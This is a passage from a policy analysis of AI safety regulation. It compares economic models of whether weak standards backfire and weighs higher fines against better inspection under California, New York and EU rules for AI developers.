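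In this example, a standard below 0.375 changes nothing, one between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety, and one above 0.5 increases it. Laufer and colleagues prove that some standard for specialists alone will reduce safety whenever the two companies share the revenue and each one's costs rise with the square of its contribution. They also prove that suitable standards for both can raise safety and both companies' profits. Each company wants the other to do more but can't rely on a promise, so a rule that binds both makes them better off.

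"Weak" here means a low standard, not a small fine or poor inspection. The model assumes that penalties are strict enough that nobody breaks the rule and that the regulator can measure safety, so it doesn't show that SB 53's small fines reduce safety. The backfiring result is also about rules that apply only to companies that adapt AI models, whereas the laws compared here apply to the companies that build them. The result would be a better argument against replacing these laws with rules for hospitals, banks and other businesses that use AI.

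Tsoy finds no such effect in a model with several competing specialists, where a minimum standard for either the specialists or the provider never lowers total safety spending. Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier model's simplified costs and its treatment of competition and bargaining. The order of events may also matter. In the earlier model, the companies agree how to share revenue before either does any safety work, whereas Tsoy's provider does its safety work first and can then charge more for a safer model. Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement, and neither paper uses data from real companies, so it is unknown how often weak rules backfire. Legislators can still reduce the risk by regulating providers as well as specialists.

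### Higher fines or better inspection

Better inspection alone can't make small fines effective. Even if California examined every developer and never made a mistake, a $1 million fine could deter a developer only from skipping work that costs up to $1 million. If the required work costs $20 million, the state needs a higher maximum fine, however much it spends on inspectors. The same is true of New York. A legislature can raise the maximum at almost no public expense.

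The case for a higher maximum fine is strongest for breaches that are easy to verify, such as a missing report, a late incident notice or a refusal to answer questions. Careful developers can avoid these fairly reliably, so a heavier fine would cost them little. A heavier fine would cost them more for breaches that depend on how an inspector interprets their framework, and it would give them a reason to promise less.

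The EU should improve inspection before raising fines, at least for the largest developers. Suppose the Commission examines a developer with a turnover of $50 billion every year, but finds only 12% of careless developers and 10% of careful ones in breach. Even if it always imposes the maximum fine, it deters carelessness only when being careless saves the developer up to $30 million a year. If better inspectors found 20% of careless developers in breach, and still 10% of careful ones, the same fine would deter carelessness that saves up to $150 million. Without better inspectors, the EU would have to raise the maximum fine from 3% of turnover to 15% to get the same deterrence, and a careful developer's average loss to false alarms would rise from $150 million to $750 million a year.

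Inspection is cheap by comparison. Yearly audits that examine internal records would cost $1 million or more per developer, or at least $10 million for ten developers. Finding qualified and independent auditors is harder, and two Californian bills address that problem. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have the state designate private bodies to certify developers, and AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and let the public report their misconduct. Under either bill, the state would still have to re-check some audits.
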